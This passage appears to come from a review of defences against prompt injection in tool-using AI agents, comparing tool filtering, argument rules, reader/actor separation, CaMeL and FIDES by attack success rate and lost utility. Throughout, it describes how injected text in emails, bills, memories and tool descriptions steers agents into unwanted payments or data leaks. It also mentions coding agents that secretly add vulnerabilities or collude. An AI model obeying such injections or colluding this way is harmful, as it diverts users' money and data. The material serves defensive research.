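Li and colleagues ran the filter with four models on four benchmarks. For AgentDojo, they averaged results over six injection texts. Their selection from Agent Security Bench (ASB) combines injections in what the agent reads with false entries in its long-term memory. AgentLAB spreads an attack over several records, such as emails and calendar entries, so that the harmful step comes only after a series of ordinary ones. MCPTox hides instructions in tool descriptions.

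The table gives each rate first without the filter, then with it. For the three benchmarks other than AgentDojo, it lists only the Qwen3-max results.

| Study | Model | Tasks | Attack | ASR | Benign utility | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | GPT-4o | AgentDojo, 76 user tasks | One strong text | 45.7% → 6.5% | 67.1% → 69.7% | 51.0% → 56.1% |
| Yu and colleagues | Gemma 4 26B | AgentDojo banking | Standard text | 46.5% → 11.8% | 79.2% → 58.3% | 64.9% → 49.7% |
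| Yin | DeepSeek-chat | AgentDojo banking | Four stock texts | 4.3% → 0.0% | – | 86.6% → 25.0% |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-max | AgentDojo | Six texts | 21.2% → 1.5% | 66.3% → 48.3% | 55.2% → 46.2% |
| Li and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | AgentDojo | Six texts | 15.5% → 2.1% | 59.8% → 42.3% | 47.7% → 40.1% |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-4.1-mini | AgentDojo | Six texts | 22.3% → 2.5% | 74.5% → 54.2% | 60.2% → 52.3% |
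| Li and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B | AgentDojo | Six texts | 26.4% → 3.5% | 52.3% → 36.4% | 40.2% → 34.2% |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-max | ASB | Injections and false memories | 40.2% → 15.2% | 71.5% → 50.1% | 46.3% → 43.4% |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-max | AgentLAB | Multi-step attacks | 76.3% → 40.4% | 62.4% → 45.3% | 35.1% → 34.1% |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-max | MCPTox | Hostile tool descriptions | 38.1% → 10.1% | 67.2% → 49.2% | 43.4% → 40.3% |

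The filter lowered the ASR every time. Only with GPT-4o did it do so without a loss of utility.

### Why the cost in completed tasks varies so much

In the three AgentDojo studies, the model chooses the tools before it reads the attack text, so that text cannot be why the filter withholds tools the user needs. The model, the software around it and the user tasks are still possible causes.

Yu and colleagues blame the choice of tools, saying the filter removed tools that the user's task needed. Yin also blames the choice of tools, but says the defence relies on the model following the filtering instruction and ruins the agent when the model does not comply.

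Yin's ASR of zero fits this explanation. In 29% of banking cases, or 168 of Yin's 576 runs, the attack needs only tools that the user's task also needs, so a correct filter would leave them in place. If the undefended rate of 4.3% applied to those runs, about seven attacks should still have succeeded. None did, perhaps because the agent often lacked the tools for the user's task as well as the attacker's. The estimate is rough because attacks don't succeed equally often in every case, but it is a reason to doubt that good tool selection explains the whole improvement.

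The software may matter as much as the model. In AgentDojo's original version, the second stage continues the conversation from the first, so the agent starts work right after its own message listing the tools. Li and colleagues could not run this version because it produced two assistant messages in a row, which made their server reject every request. They rewrote the second stage to start a new conversation with one user message containing the task and the names of the permitted tools.

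With the rewritten filter, the four models had similar losses. Benign utility on AgentDojo fell by 16 to 20 percentage points, and each model kept between 69% and 74% of its original benign utility on every benchmark, which is a little surprising given how much the benchmarks differ. By contrast, in the studies that used AgentDojo's own filter, the change in utility under attack ranged from a gain of 5 points with GPT-4o to a loss of 62 with DeepSeek-chat. One possible reason is that some models handle a conversation poorly when it already ends in their own message. None of these studies tested this by running both versions of the filter on the same model and tasks.

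The drop in completed tasks also depends on which tasks are tested, especially in a small sample. The banking workplace has only 16 user tasks, so a filter that always withholds a tool needed for one of them lowers the completion rate by 6.25 points. The loss of 20.8 points that Yu and colleagues measured could come from three or four tasks. Many banking requests also combine reading with acting, as in the example of the bill, so the model has more chances to leave out a needed tool than it does with a request to summarise some emails.

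Shavit suggests that an agent whose filtered list lacks a needed tool may finish the task another way, which would help explain why GPT-4o's performance did not drop. The more recent GPT-5.2 still left a needed tool out of its plans in about 15% of attack-free runs in Shavit's audit.

A loss of utility matters more when attacks are rare. Suppose an assistant handles 100,000 requests, of which 100 contain an injection. At the rates Yu and colleagues measured, the filter would stop about 35 of those attacks and make the assistant fail about 21,000 tasks it would otherwise have completed. That might be acceptable if one successful attack could empty a company's bank account, but it would not be for an assistant that mostly answers questions about a calendar.

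### Why different numbers of attacks get through

The undefended rate limits how many attacks a filter can stop, and it depends heavily on the injection text. When Debenedetti and colleagues tried three simpler texts on GPT-4o, only 4% to 6% of attacks succeeded. Yin's experiment used similarly simple texts and left out the strong one from the 2024 experiment. This probably explains much of its low undefended rate of 4.3% (25 of 576 attacks), although DeepSeek-chat may also have been more resistant to injection. Of the 25 successful attacks, 19 used the same text.

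The filter prevented all 25 attacks, but with so few to stop, that result has little value. The agent completed about 355 fewer user tasks over the same 576 runs, or roughly 14 fewer for each attack prevented. Yin also found 11 attack calls in the wider experiment that AgentDojo's official checks had missed, so small differences between very low rates deserve little weight.

The averages in Li and colleagues' study can hide a stronger attack. With the filter, Qwen3-max's ASR averaged 1.5% across six injection texts, but if every success came from one text, that text would have succeeded 9% of the time. Li and colleagues report that the filter remained noticeably weaker when the attack needed only the task's own tools, especially against two of the stronger texts.

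The filter's ASR was higher for Yu and colleagues than for Shavit, although the undefended rates were almost the same. The mix of tasks probably explains the difference. Even a perfect filter would leave the attack possible in 84 of Yu and colleagues' 288 banking runs. If all 34 successes were among those 84, the attack worked in 40% of them, which is close to the undefended rate of 46.5%. The comparison for GPT-4o gave a similar result. In both experiments, the filter seems to have blocked most attacks that needed an extra tool and had little effect on the others.

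On the remaining benchmarks, the kind of attack made more difference than the model:

| Benchmark | Share of successful attacks the filter prevented, across models |
|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 86% to 93% |
| MCPTox | 68% to 73% |
| ASB | 57% to 62% |
| AgentLAB | 45% to 47% |

The filter's weakest result was on AgentLAB, where Qwen3-max's attack success rate was still 40.4%. When attacks succeeded, the tools the filter left in place must have been enough to carry them out. Li and colleagues could not complete the AgentLAB runs for Gemma 3 27B because the conversations were too long for the model.

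MCPTox falls outside the usual threat model, and the filter itself reads its hostile tool descriptions. The attack success rate still fell from 38.1% to 10.1% with Qwen3-max. A likely reason is that the filter often drops the hostile tool as irrelevant, so the agent doesn't see its description in the second stage.

The benefit also shrinks as models get better at ignoring the stock texts. Shavit planned to repeat the experiment with GPT-5.2 and first ran a small pilot without any defence. The model read the injection in all 20 attacked runs and never followed it. Shavit then tested no defences, because there were no successful attacks to prevent. The pilot is too small to show that GPT-5.2 is safe, but the large reductions in these experiments came from models that followed the injection fairly often. With a newer model, the filter could still reduce utility while adding very little measurable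 security.

### What fixed attacks leave untested

All of these experiments use static attacks. AgentLAB's attacks come closest to being adaptive, because its designers had other AI agents improve them over many attempts. But those agents refined the attacks against a different model, and Li and colleagues replayed the finished texts unchanged.

An attacker cannot restore a withheld tool by rewording a document, so that part of the protection should survive adaptive attacks, as long as the user's next task starts with a clean context. When the permitted tools are enough to carry out the attack, the result still depends on whether the text persuades the model, and a small improvement in the attack can matter. When Debenedetti and colleagues counted a case as lost if any of four stock texts worked, GPT-4o's undefended ASR rose by about ten points. They did not report the same test with the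 tool filter on.

Attackers can also choose goals that need only the tools a task is likely to use. Many of AgentDojo's attack cases make little sense for an attacker, such as trying to change a password when the user is only asking about their spending. Somebody who plants text in an invoice can guess that the person reading it has a payment tool available, and can aim for a payment. If real attackers choose their goals this way, the tools a task needs would be enough for the attack in far more than 17% of cases, and the filter's real ASR would be higher than the benchmark suggests, even with a perfect tool list.

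AgentDojo's user tasks also suit the filter, because a careful reader can often work out the necessary tools from the request alone. Debenedetti and colleagues called for harder tasks whose tools nobody can list in advance, which AgentDyn later emphasised. For such tasks, the filter can include every tool that might become necessary, which gives the attacker more tools to misuse, or it can keep the list short and risk leaving the task unfinished.

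## Experiments that also restrict how each tool is used

A list of allowed tools cannot stop an attacker from redirecting a bill payment, because the user's task also needs the payment tool. A rule can prevent this by restricting the tool's *arguments*, the values the agent fills in when it calls the tool, such as the recipient and amount of a payment. A rule might allow payments to one account only, or Slack messages only to Alice. Ordinary software checks each call against the rule before running the tool.

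The difficulty is deciding which values to permit. Researchers have taken them from the user's request, from a written policy and from documents the user names.

### A plan drawn from the request alone

Shavit bases the restrictions only on the request. Before the agent reads any data, GPT-5.2 receives the request and the full tool catalogue and writes a plan, called an intent graph. For each step, the plan lists the tools the agent may use, any limits on their arguments and any steps that must come first. GPT-5.2 may limit an argument only when the request fixes its value, so the plan leaves open any value the agent will have to look up.

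Code then checks every call against the plan, which takes about six microseconds. It blocks a call if the tool isn't in the plan or an earlier step hasn't been done yet. If only the arguments are wrong, it flags the call.

In one AgentDojo task, the user asks who else is invited to a networking event and wants their email addresses and a summary. The plan contains only calendar and contact lookups. The event's description contains an injected instruction to email an outside address. The undefended agent followed this instruction. The audit allows the two lookups and blocks the email.

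Shavit applied the audit to logs of GPT-4o's runs on 76 held-out tasks. An attack counts as successful if it worked in the original run and the audit would have missed its first malicious call. The last two columns show the share of attack-free tasks in which the audit flagged or blocked at least one call, with blocked calls also counted as flagged.

| Checks | ASR | Benign tasks flagged | Benign tasks blocked |
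|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | – | – |
| Tool list | 10.2% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Tool list and argument limits | 5.5% | 32.9% | 16.2% |
| Tool list, argument limits and ordering | 3.3% | 40.4% | 31.1% |

The tool list prevents most of the attacks. Argument limits stop nearly half of the rest, but they double the share of benign tasks flagged. They can't stop many more attacks because requests leave so many argument values unspecified. The model set no argument limit in 61% of the plans' steps.

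Argument limits and ordering each flag about 3.5 percentage points more benign tasks for every percentage point of ASR they remove. Ordering is still the worse trade-off, because the audit blocks out-of-order calls outright, which nearly doubles the share of blocked tasks. By contrast, a person or another model could review a flagged argument and release the call. The 5.5% figure assumes that this reviewer never releases an attack.

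Shavit tested such a reviewer, again using GPT-5.2. The reviewer receives the request, the plan and the earlier calls, but not the text the tools returned, so injected text can reach it only if the agent copies that text into an argument. In the version without ordering and with simple lookups exempt from the audit, the reviewer released 7 of 28 flagged legitimate calls and none of 226 flagged harmful ones. The share of benign tasks flagged fell from 27.6% to 21.1%.

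### Which calls can go unchecked

Many of the false alarms came from calls that only read the user's own data, such as chat messages. These made up 32 of the 73 legitimate calls that the full audit flagged in one set of plans. Shavit therefore exempted the 44 tools that can only read such data. This cut the share of benign tasks blocked from 31.1% to 23.2% for the full audit, and from 16.2% to 8.8% for the version without ordering.

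The exemption did not weaken security at the step where an attack does its harm. If an injection tells the agent to find a security code in the inbox and email it to a stranger, the search now goes through unchecked, but the audit still blocks the email. When ASR was measured at the first malicious call that is not such a lookup, it was 2.0% for the full audit and 4.3% for the version without ordering, both with and without the exemption.

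When measured at the first malicious call of any kind, the full audit's ASR appears to rise from 3.3% to 11.4%, because the unchecked searches now count as misses. Shavit introduced the harmful-step measure after noticing this effect, and reports both measures. The harmful-step measure is more informative, provided the exempt tools cannot send anything out.

Web fetches do not meet that condition, because a web address can carry data out. When Shavit exempted web fetches too, the full audit's harmful-step ASR rose from 2.0% to 5.8%.

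### What replaying old logs gets wrong

The agent in a log was never told that the audit would have refused a call. A live agent might respond to the refusal by reaching the attacker's goal another way, so replay overstates security. Replay also understates utility, because Shavit's estimate counts any task with a blocked call as failed, even though a live agent might finish the task another way.

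By that estimate, an agent restricted only by the tool list completes 60.1% of benign tasks. With AgentDojo's similar tool filter, agents completed 69.7% in live runs. Different models wrote the two lists, so the gap is only suggestive. Shavit has no live result for the audit, because the newer model in the pilot followed none of the injections.

Yu and colleagues tested NOMOS, their system for checking tool calls against a written policy, on recorded conversations and in live runs. The recordings came from τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark without injections. In conversations where the agent had completed the task, NOMOS's airline rules would have refused 31 of its 43 flight changes. Most such refusals occurred because the agent had made a second change on a single confirmation from the customer. In live runs, the agent could ask again after a refusal, and it completed 47.6% of tasks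 with the rules and 39.2% without them.

Live runs also reveal mistakes that a replay could not have predicted. In one attacked AgentDojo run, NOMOS blocked the agent from deleting the file the user wanted removed, and the agent then deleted a different file, which neither the user nor the attacker had asked for.

### Progent's rules for each request

A plan written in advance is a poor fit for a request such as "do what Alice's to-do email says", because the necessary tools depend on the email. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, let a language model revise the rules during the task:

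1. The model writes the first rules from the user's request and the tool descriptions. For the to-do email, these allow only a search for that message.
2. Software checks each call against the rules and refuses any call that no rule allows. The agent gets an error message and can try something else.
3. After a call, the model may propose new rules based on what the tool returned. If Alice's list asks for a summary on Slack, the model proposes adding the tools for reading email and posting to Slack.
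4. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold, checks whether the new rules would allow any call that the current rules refuse. If they would not, the software applies them automatically. If they would, the change needs approval.

Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model can limit messages to that name without approval, because the change only removes permissions. Any change that permits more calls needs somebody's approval. An injection may cause the model to propose a rule that allows email to an attacker, but the solver will detect the wider permission. On AgentDojo, only 6% of updates needed approval.

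With GPT-4o as both the agent and the rule writer, the ASR fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. Shi and colleagues excluded two injection tasks in which the attacker wants the agent to choose a different hotel, because such an attack can stay within the permissions the task needs. They also let the agent use non-sensitive read-only tools freely.

The 1.0% ASR was measured with software approving every expansion automatically, to simulate a careless user, so it does not depend on the approval step. The ASR was 2.5% when the initial rules stayed unchanged throughout the task, and zero when a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion. That reviewer never allowed payments to unrestricted recipients and rejected every malicious address. Most users would be less careful. In the developers' own tests, attacks aimed at the rule-updating model raised the ASR only slightly.

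### NOMOS's rules from a written policy

NOMOS takes its rules from a policy document, and they stay the same whatever the user asks. A language model makes five attempts to turn each clause into rules, and the software keeps the rules that appear in at least three. The software also checks that each rule can work. In a retail policy, for example, the model turned "authenticate the customer first" into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two tools that authenticate customers. When Yu and colleagues switched off all the checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not work.

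For AgentDojo's banking workplace, the system produced three rules:

- Money may go only to a recipient the user has named or who appears in the account's transaction history.
- A new password must come from the user's own messages.
- The agent may make a change only if the user asked for one.

The software takes its facts only from the user's messages and tool results, never from the agent's statements. So if an injection convinces the agent that the user has approved a payment, the agent's belief does not affect the check.

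Yu and colleagues ran NOMOS and Progent on the same banking tasks, with Gemma 4 26B as the agent and as Progent's rule writer:

| Defence | ASR | Benign utility | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 79.2% | 64.9% |
| Progent | 5.6% | 62.5% | 52.1% |
| NOMOS | 0.0% | 70.8% | 67.4% |

Both had a lower ASR than the tool filter, which had an ASR of 11.8% in the same experiment. Progent's ASR is higher here than in its developers' test, perhaps because banking has the largest share of attacks that need only the task's own tools, and because a different model wrote the rules.

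The comparison has several weaknesses. Yu and colleagues developed one of the two systems. AgentDojo has no written policy, so they wrote one, then revised it after seeing how it affected attack-free banking runs. This means the 70.8% is not a clean measure of utility. There were only 16 user tasks, and the difference in benign utility between NOMOS and Progent is within the margin of error. The difference in utility under attack is better supported, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 29 points.

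Injections still caused some payments even though the ASR was zero. In 8 of the 288 attacked runs, the agent followed an injected order to pay somebody but sent the money to a recipient in the user's transaction history. The rules permit this, and the benchmark doesn't count it as a success because the attacker receives nothing. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, it happened in 11 of 140 runs, and the payments totalled $41,250. The third rule should have prevented these payments, but the software treats any payment to a known recipient as one the user requested. An attacker who got into the transaction history would also become a permitted recipient.

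### The bill-payment task

In the banking task of paying a bill stored in a file, "bill-december-2023.txt", only the file gives the recipient's account number.

Progent's rule writer starts from the request, which shows that the agent needs the payment tool but doesn't give an account number to put in the rule. If the rule allows any recipient, an injected account number passes the check. Of the 16 attacks that succeeded against Progent, 12 came from this task and another request to pay a bill "like last month". The other four came from requests to send somebody a refund, which also didn't specify the account.

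NOMOS blocked all the attempted payments to the attacker in those tasks. Its rule allows a payment only if the user has named the recipient or paid them before, and the attacker's account met neither condition. The genuine account number in the December bill also met neither, so NOMOS also blocked the legitimate payment when there was no attack.

If a rule lets the agent pay account numbers found in the file, anyone who can alter the file could divert a payment. Blocking those numbers would prevent the user from paying a new supplier. A person could check the number with the supplier, but the agent would have to stop and wait.

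The same conflict explains why NOMOS costs so much more in some workplaces than in others:

| Workplace | ASR, without → with NOMOS | Benign utility, without → with NOMOS |
|---|---|---|
| Travel agency | 10.0% → 3.6% | 75.0% → 70.0% |
| Banking | 46.5% → 0.0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |
| Workspace | 7.3% → 0.0% | 87.5% → 65.0% |
| Slack | 70.5% → 0.0% | 90.5% → 14.3% |

Travel users mostly name the hotel, and banking users mostly name the payee or have paid them before. Slack users often ask the agent to open a link that a colleague posted or to message someone it must first look up. The rules block these actions because the user never specified the link or the person.

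An earlier set of Slack rules was identical except that one rule checked an argument that some of the tools don't have, so it never applied to those tools. With that fault, benign utility was 57.1% and the ASR was 14.3%. Correcting the rule reduced the ASR to zero but also lowered utility to 14.3%.

### ToolFence's rules about where a value came from

As a compromise, Li and colleagues' ToolFence lets a rule allow a value that the agent finds by reading, but only if it comes from a source the user chose. For the bill, the rule could require the recipient to appear in the file-reading tool's output, which would exclude an account number in an unrelated email.

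Before the agent starts, a language model turns the request into a set of permissions. Each permission names a tool and says how often the agent may use it. It also puts every argument into one of three classes:

- *Attested:* the exact value must appear in the user's request or in a trusted record.
- *Derived:* the value must come from the output of a particular tool in the current session.
- *Free:* the agent may choose the value, because it has no bearing on security.

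Ordinary software checks the tool, the arguments, the stage of the task and the number of uses left. If the user asked for one payment, the agent can't make it twice. When the agent tries something that no permission covers, a separate model can grant a new permission. That model receives the request and a description of where each argument must come from, but not the arguments' values. The agent must then repeat the call, and the software checks the values.

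With Qwen3-max as the agent, Li and colleagues measured these changes:

| Benchmark | ASR | Benign utility | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 21.2% → 0.0% | 66.3% → 64.3% | 55.2% → 62.1% |
| ASB | 40.2% → 4.2% | 71.5% → 67.2% | 46.3% → 48.4% |
| AgentLAB | 76.3% → 29.4% | 62.4% → 61.1% | 35.1% → 50.3% |
| MCPTox | 38.1% → 6.1% | 67.2% → 65.4% | 43.4% → 56.2% |

ToolFence reduced benign utility on AgentDojo by 2 points, compared with 18 for the tool filter. In a sample of 200 AgentDojo cases, runs with ToolFence took 1.63 times as long as runs with no defence.

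Li and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time, using Llama 3.3 70B on ASB. Without the argument checks, the ASR rose from 5.1% to 24.0%, while utility under attack hardly changed. When they kept those checks but allowed no new permissions during the task, the ASR stayed about the same, but utility under attack fell from 44.3% to 35.8%, below the level with no defence. This suggests that the initial permissions often leave out something the task needs.

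Checking a value's source can't stop every attack on the bill-payment task, because an attacker who can edit the bill can put their own account number in the file the user chose. ToolFence's perfect score on AgentDojo is less informative for this task than for others, because the instructions to one of its reviewing models use "bill-december-2023.txt" as an example of a payment to allow. A deployed system's instructions would not contain the answer to a user's request.

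In a separate test, ToolFence's full set of checks let through five of 285 unauthorised calls. All five came from a banking task in which the user's own request gives the attacker's account number as a new landlord's.

AgentLAB's multi-step attacks were the hardest to stop, because they can make the harmful action look like a necessary part of the user's task. The reviewing model may then grant an overly broad permission, which the software will enforce as written.

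## Experiments that separate reading from acting

Progent, NOMOS and ToolFence all leave reading and acting to one model. In the simplest test, splitting the work between a reader and an actor stopped 647 of 649 attacks, but nobody measured how much useful work the assistant could still do. Stricter versions stop almost every ordinary injection, but can reduce the number of tasks the agent completes by more than half. False information in a document is harder to stop.

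### An email reader that cannot send

Cheng and Tsao (2026), in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, split an email assistant into two agents, both running on gpt-5-mini. The reader receives the raw emails and has only one tool, which stores a summary. The actor can fetch the stored summary and send email, but never receives the raw emails. The platform enforces this division, so no injection can make the reader send anything.

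Cheng and Tsao also tested structured output, which requires the summary to fill four fields: the sender, the subject, a summary of the body and a list of action items. This format is meant to remove the persuasive wording around an injected instruction. They used a simple pattern checker to search the summaries for suspicious text without blocking it, so that they could count how often injected content got into a summary.

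The attacks come from LLMail-Inject, a Microsoft challenge in which participants tried to make an email assistant send unauthorised messages. They made 461,640 submissions against defended assistants running on older models. Cheng and Tsao started from 41,173 successful submissions and removed duplicates, which left 22,899 different texts. Against a single gpt-5-mini agent with no defence, 649 of these texts succeeded, or 2.83%. Cheng and Tsao then tested the defences on those 649 alone:

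| Scenario | Attacks | Structured output alone | Separation alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two emails | 149 | 6 (4.0%) | 1 (0.7%) | 0 |
| Ten emails | 211 | 30 (14.2%) | 1 (0.5%) | 0 |
| Ten emails, with a search step | 116 | 7 (6.0%) | 0 | 0 |
| Same, but the attacker wants budget figures | 173 | 49 (28.3%) | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 649 | 92 (14.18%) | 2 (0.31%) | 0 |

On this pool, the undefended agent has an ASR of 100% because Cheng and Tsao kept only the attacks that had succeeded against it. Its ASR on the full set was 2.83%. The agent's behaviour varies from run to run, so it might have resisted some of the 649 attacks on a second attempt. If so, part of each defence's reduction from 100% is due to chance.

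The comparison between the defences is more reliable, because all of them faced the same attacks. Separation let through two attacks, compared with 92 for structured output alone. With structured output alone, one agent still reads the raw email while holding the sending tool, so an injection can make it send a message whatever the summary's format. Adding structured output to separation reduced successful attacks from two to none, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

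The platform guarantees only that the reader cannot send email. With both measures in place, injected content still reached 63.7% of the summaries (about 413). Some of these may have been harmless, since an email address alone could trigger the checker. Even so, the actor reads text that an outsider has influenced, which Willison's dual-LLM pattern forbids. If a summary includes an injected instruction, only the actor's own judgement prevents it from obeying.

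Nobody tried to exploit this weakness. The challenge participants wrote their attacks for an assistant that reads the emails itself, and Cheng and Tsao replayed those attacks unchanged. They acknowledge that an attack designed to survive the summary and hand-over might succeed.

Cheng and Tsao did not measure benign utility either. The user's task was only to summarise email, so a single agent with a correct tool filter would have stopped all 649 attacks. Separation has its advantage over filtering when a request also involves sending email, and the experiment included no such request.

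### The cost of working from summaries

Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) measured the drawbacks of a similar design in *ORBIT*, a framework for testing groups of agents. Their dual-LLM defence passes every tool result to a reader model with no tools. The reader summarises the content, describes any instructions neutrally instead of repeating them, and adds a warning if the content looks hostile. The actor model receives only this summary.

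The table gives each rate without the defence, then with it. In the coding tasks, several agents fix different bugs in one shared repository.

| Attack | Model | ASR | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user asks for harmful actions in a browser | Qwen3-235B | 36% → 9% | 94.2% → 88.5% |
| The user asks for malware | GPT-4o | 11.2% → 8.8% | 48.0% → 42.0% |
| One coding agent secretly adds a vulnerability | GPT-5.4 | 72% → 48% | 55.5% → 46.5% |
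| Two coding agents secretly add one together | GPT-5.4 | 30% → 24% | 55.5% → 46.5% |

None of these attacks is an indirect prompt injection. In the browser and malware tests, the harmful request comes from the user, whose requests the actor is supposed to read. The hostile coding agents get their instructions from their own system prompts. The reader rewrites only outside material, so it removes none of these instructions. It might remove the notes that colluding agents leave for each other in shared files, but the 6-point fall in that test is within the margin of error.

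Hagag and colleagues mark only the fall in harmful browsing as statistically significant. GPT-4o judged the undefended browser runs and GPT-4.1 judged the defended ones, so part of that fall may come from the change of judge. With the defence, the model also refused 82% of the harmful tasks at the planning stage, compared with 14% without it. The reader's warnings may have made the model more likely to refuse, which is a different effect from isolating the actor.

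ORBIT supports indirect injection attacks, but Hagag and colleagues did not run the dual-LLM defence against them. Their results therefore show more about how the defence affects task performance than about its security. In the coding tasks, it lowered the share of bugs fixed by about 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.0) even when there was no attack. Hagag and colleagues attribute the loss to summaries that omit information the actor needs. The other three defences, a security warning in the prompt and two kinds of monitoring model, did not measurably reduce performance on these tasks.

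### CaMeL's results

In CaMeL, the actor plans from the user's request alone, without even a summary of the untrusted documents. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in its developers' own AgentDojo tests, with comparable task performance.

*SecureClaw* (2026) later re-ran CaMeL's released code and confirmed its security result, but found a much larger loss of utility. None of AgentDojo's 629 attacks succeeded. However, the agent completed only 29 of the 97 user tasks (29.9%) when there was no attack, and the user's task in 195 of the 629 attacked runs (31.0%). Progent completed 59 of the 97 tasks in the same comparison.

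The re-run may underestimate CaMeL, because the developers of a competing defence carried it out and had to connect CaMeL to the benchmark through an adapter, which could itself cause failures. The result also depends on the language model, because the actor has to write a correct program before the documents are read. A model that writes better programs should complete more tasks with the same protection.

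Writing the program once saves computation. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted CaMeL and FIDES to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The CaMeL version used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent. The FIDES version used 29.6 times as many because it sends the planning model the full history again at every step.

### Handing work to another agent

CaMeL protects one agent at a time, and its protection can fail when agents give each other work. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, a paper co-written by one of CaMeL's developers, demonstrated this with three agents that each ran CaMeL on GPT-5.2. The user asked for a summary of all job applicants to go to Julie on Slack. The work went through these steps:

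1. A coordinating agent asked a database agent for the applicants' details, which included an injection.
2. The coordinator's reader summarised the details. Its actor never saw them.
3. The coordinator inserted the summary into a written request to a third agent, which could send Slack messages and email.
4. The third agent treated the whole request as its user's instructions, so its actor read the injected text. It then wrote a program that messaged Julie and also emailed the data to an outside address.

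The injection did not change the programs of the first two agents. Text that one agent had correctly handled as untrusted became trusted when it arrived as part of a request. Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove that, under a mild assumption about what the agents can do, this gap exists in every hierarchy of two or more agents that has a tool with untrusted results.

Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends the instructions and the untrusted values separately and keeps the labels attached. The receiving actor reads the instructions but handles the values only by name. On an AgentDojo extension with several agents, the attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Few of the benchmark's attacks probably exploited the hand-over, since CaMeL on each agent already stopped nearly all of them, but the Slack example shows what can happen when one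 does. Peters-Gill and colleagues report that multi-CaMeL lowers utility less for more capable models, and only modestly for the strongest.

Every agent ran without policies on where data may go. The zero result therefore shows that no injection in the benchmark added an unwanted action, but it doesn't show that an injection could not corrupt the data in an action the user wanted.

### FIDES and hiding only what is necessary

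FIDES, a Microsoft system, lets the actor read trusted results directly and hides others only when reading them would restrict what it can do next. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe how it works:

1. Software labels each tool result as trusted or untrusted, and records who may read it.
2. If a result would make the actor's context less trusted or more confidential, the software stores it in a variable and gives the actor only the variable's name.
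3. If the actor needs something from the variable, a reader without tools can extract it in a fixed format, such as a yes or no.
4. Before a consequential call, such as sending an email, the software checks the labels. It refuses the call if untrusted content has influenced the actor, or if confidential data would go to somebody without permission to read it.

An actor asked to summarise project emails and send the summary to a manager can pass the emails along by name without reading them. Costa and colleagues call a task *data-independent* if one sequence of tool calls and one final response solve it whatever the data contain. The actor can complete such a task with the contents hidden. A request to complete today's to-do list is data-dependent, because the list determines which tools the actor needs. The actor must then learn something about the contents, but it loses the right to act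 if it reads untrusted text in full. A fixed-format answer is a compromise between reading the full text and seeing none of it.

In Costa and colleagues' tests, FIDES stopped every injection in AgentDojo when its policy was on. With the policy off, some attacks succeeded even though FIDES still hid untrusted results, so the guarantee depends on the policy's label checks. With the policy on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks with GPT-4o than a basic agent under the same kind of policy, and 16% more with o1, a reasoning model. Without the policy, the added complexity of hiding and revealing data reduced utility by 6.3%.

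### Tool filtering, FIDES's policy and provenance rules compared

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) tests three defences on the same GPT-4o agent: AgentDojo's tool filter, FIDES's policy and its own *provenance* policy, which checks where the values in each tool call came from.

Suppose the user asks the agent to read a web page and email a summary to Jo. Under FIDES's policy, an agent that has read the page can no longer send the email. The provenance policy allows the email because the user named Jo. It permits an action only if the user asked for that kind of action and the recipient or target comes from the user's request or a trusted record. If the user only describes the target, as in "delete the largest file", the software itself finds the largest file in the listing and refuses to delete any other.

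On its own, this last rule would let the agent delete a second file, because a fresh listing after the first deletion has a new largest file. The software also refuses a deletion if a different file was the largest in any listing the agent has seen.

Palumbo and colleagues tested every defence with and without a *repeated user prompt*, which restates the user's request after each batch of tool results. They ran each combination five times on 97 user tasks and 949 attack cases. In the table, the figure after each slash shows the result with the repeated prompt.

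| Defence | ASR | Benign utility | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.2% / 14.1% | 79.0% / 83.7% | 56.9% / 72.5% |
| Tool filter | 4.2% / 3.1% | 72.4% / 73.4% | 63.5% / 69.5% |
| FIDES's policy | 1.5% / 0.6% | 32.2% / 33.2% | 31.0% / 34.4% |
| Provenance policy | 1.7% / 0.9% | 57.3% / 62.5% | 49.4% / 63.8% |

The repeated prompt lowered the attack success rate in every case without reducing utility. It is easy to add, but it does not guarantee that an attack will fail.

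With the repeated prompt on, the tool filter prevented 11 successful attacks per 100 attacked runs, but the agent completed about 10 fewer ordinary tasks per 100. Replacing the filter with the provenance policy prevented about two more attacks but reduced completed tasks by another 11. FIDES's policy had nearly the same attack success rate as the provenance policy, but the agent completed barely half as many tasks. For an assistant that faces few attacks, the filter offers the best trade-off of the three between security and task completion.

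Most of the remaining successes under the two policies were not harmful actions. One Slack attack counts as successful if the agent attempts certain calls, even when the software blocks them. Excluding those cases, and with the repeated prompt on, FIDES's policy let through 12 of 4,745 attacks and the provenance policy let through 10. In all of these, the attacker wanted the agent to recommend a particular hotel in its answer. The agent can do that without a tool call, so neither policy could block it.

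Without the repeated prompt, the provenance policy also allowed three unwanted hotel bookings. The injected instruction was to book an expensive hotel on the dates the user had requested. The hotel was in a trusted catalogue, and the policy did not check the user's limits on price and rating.

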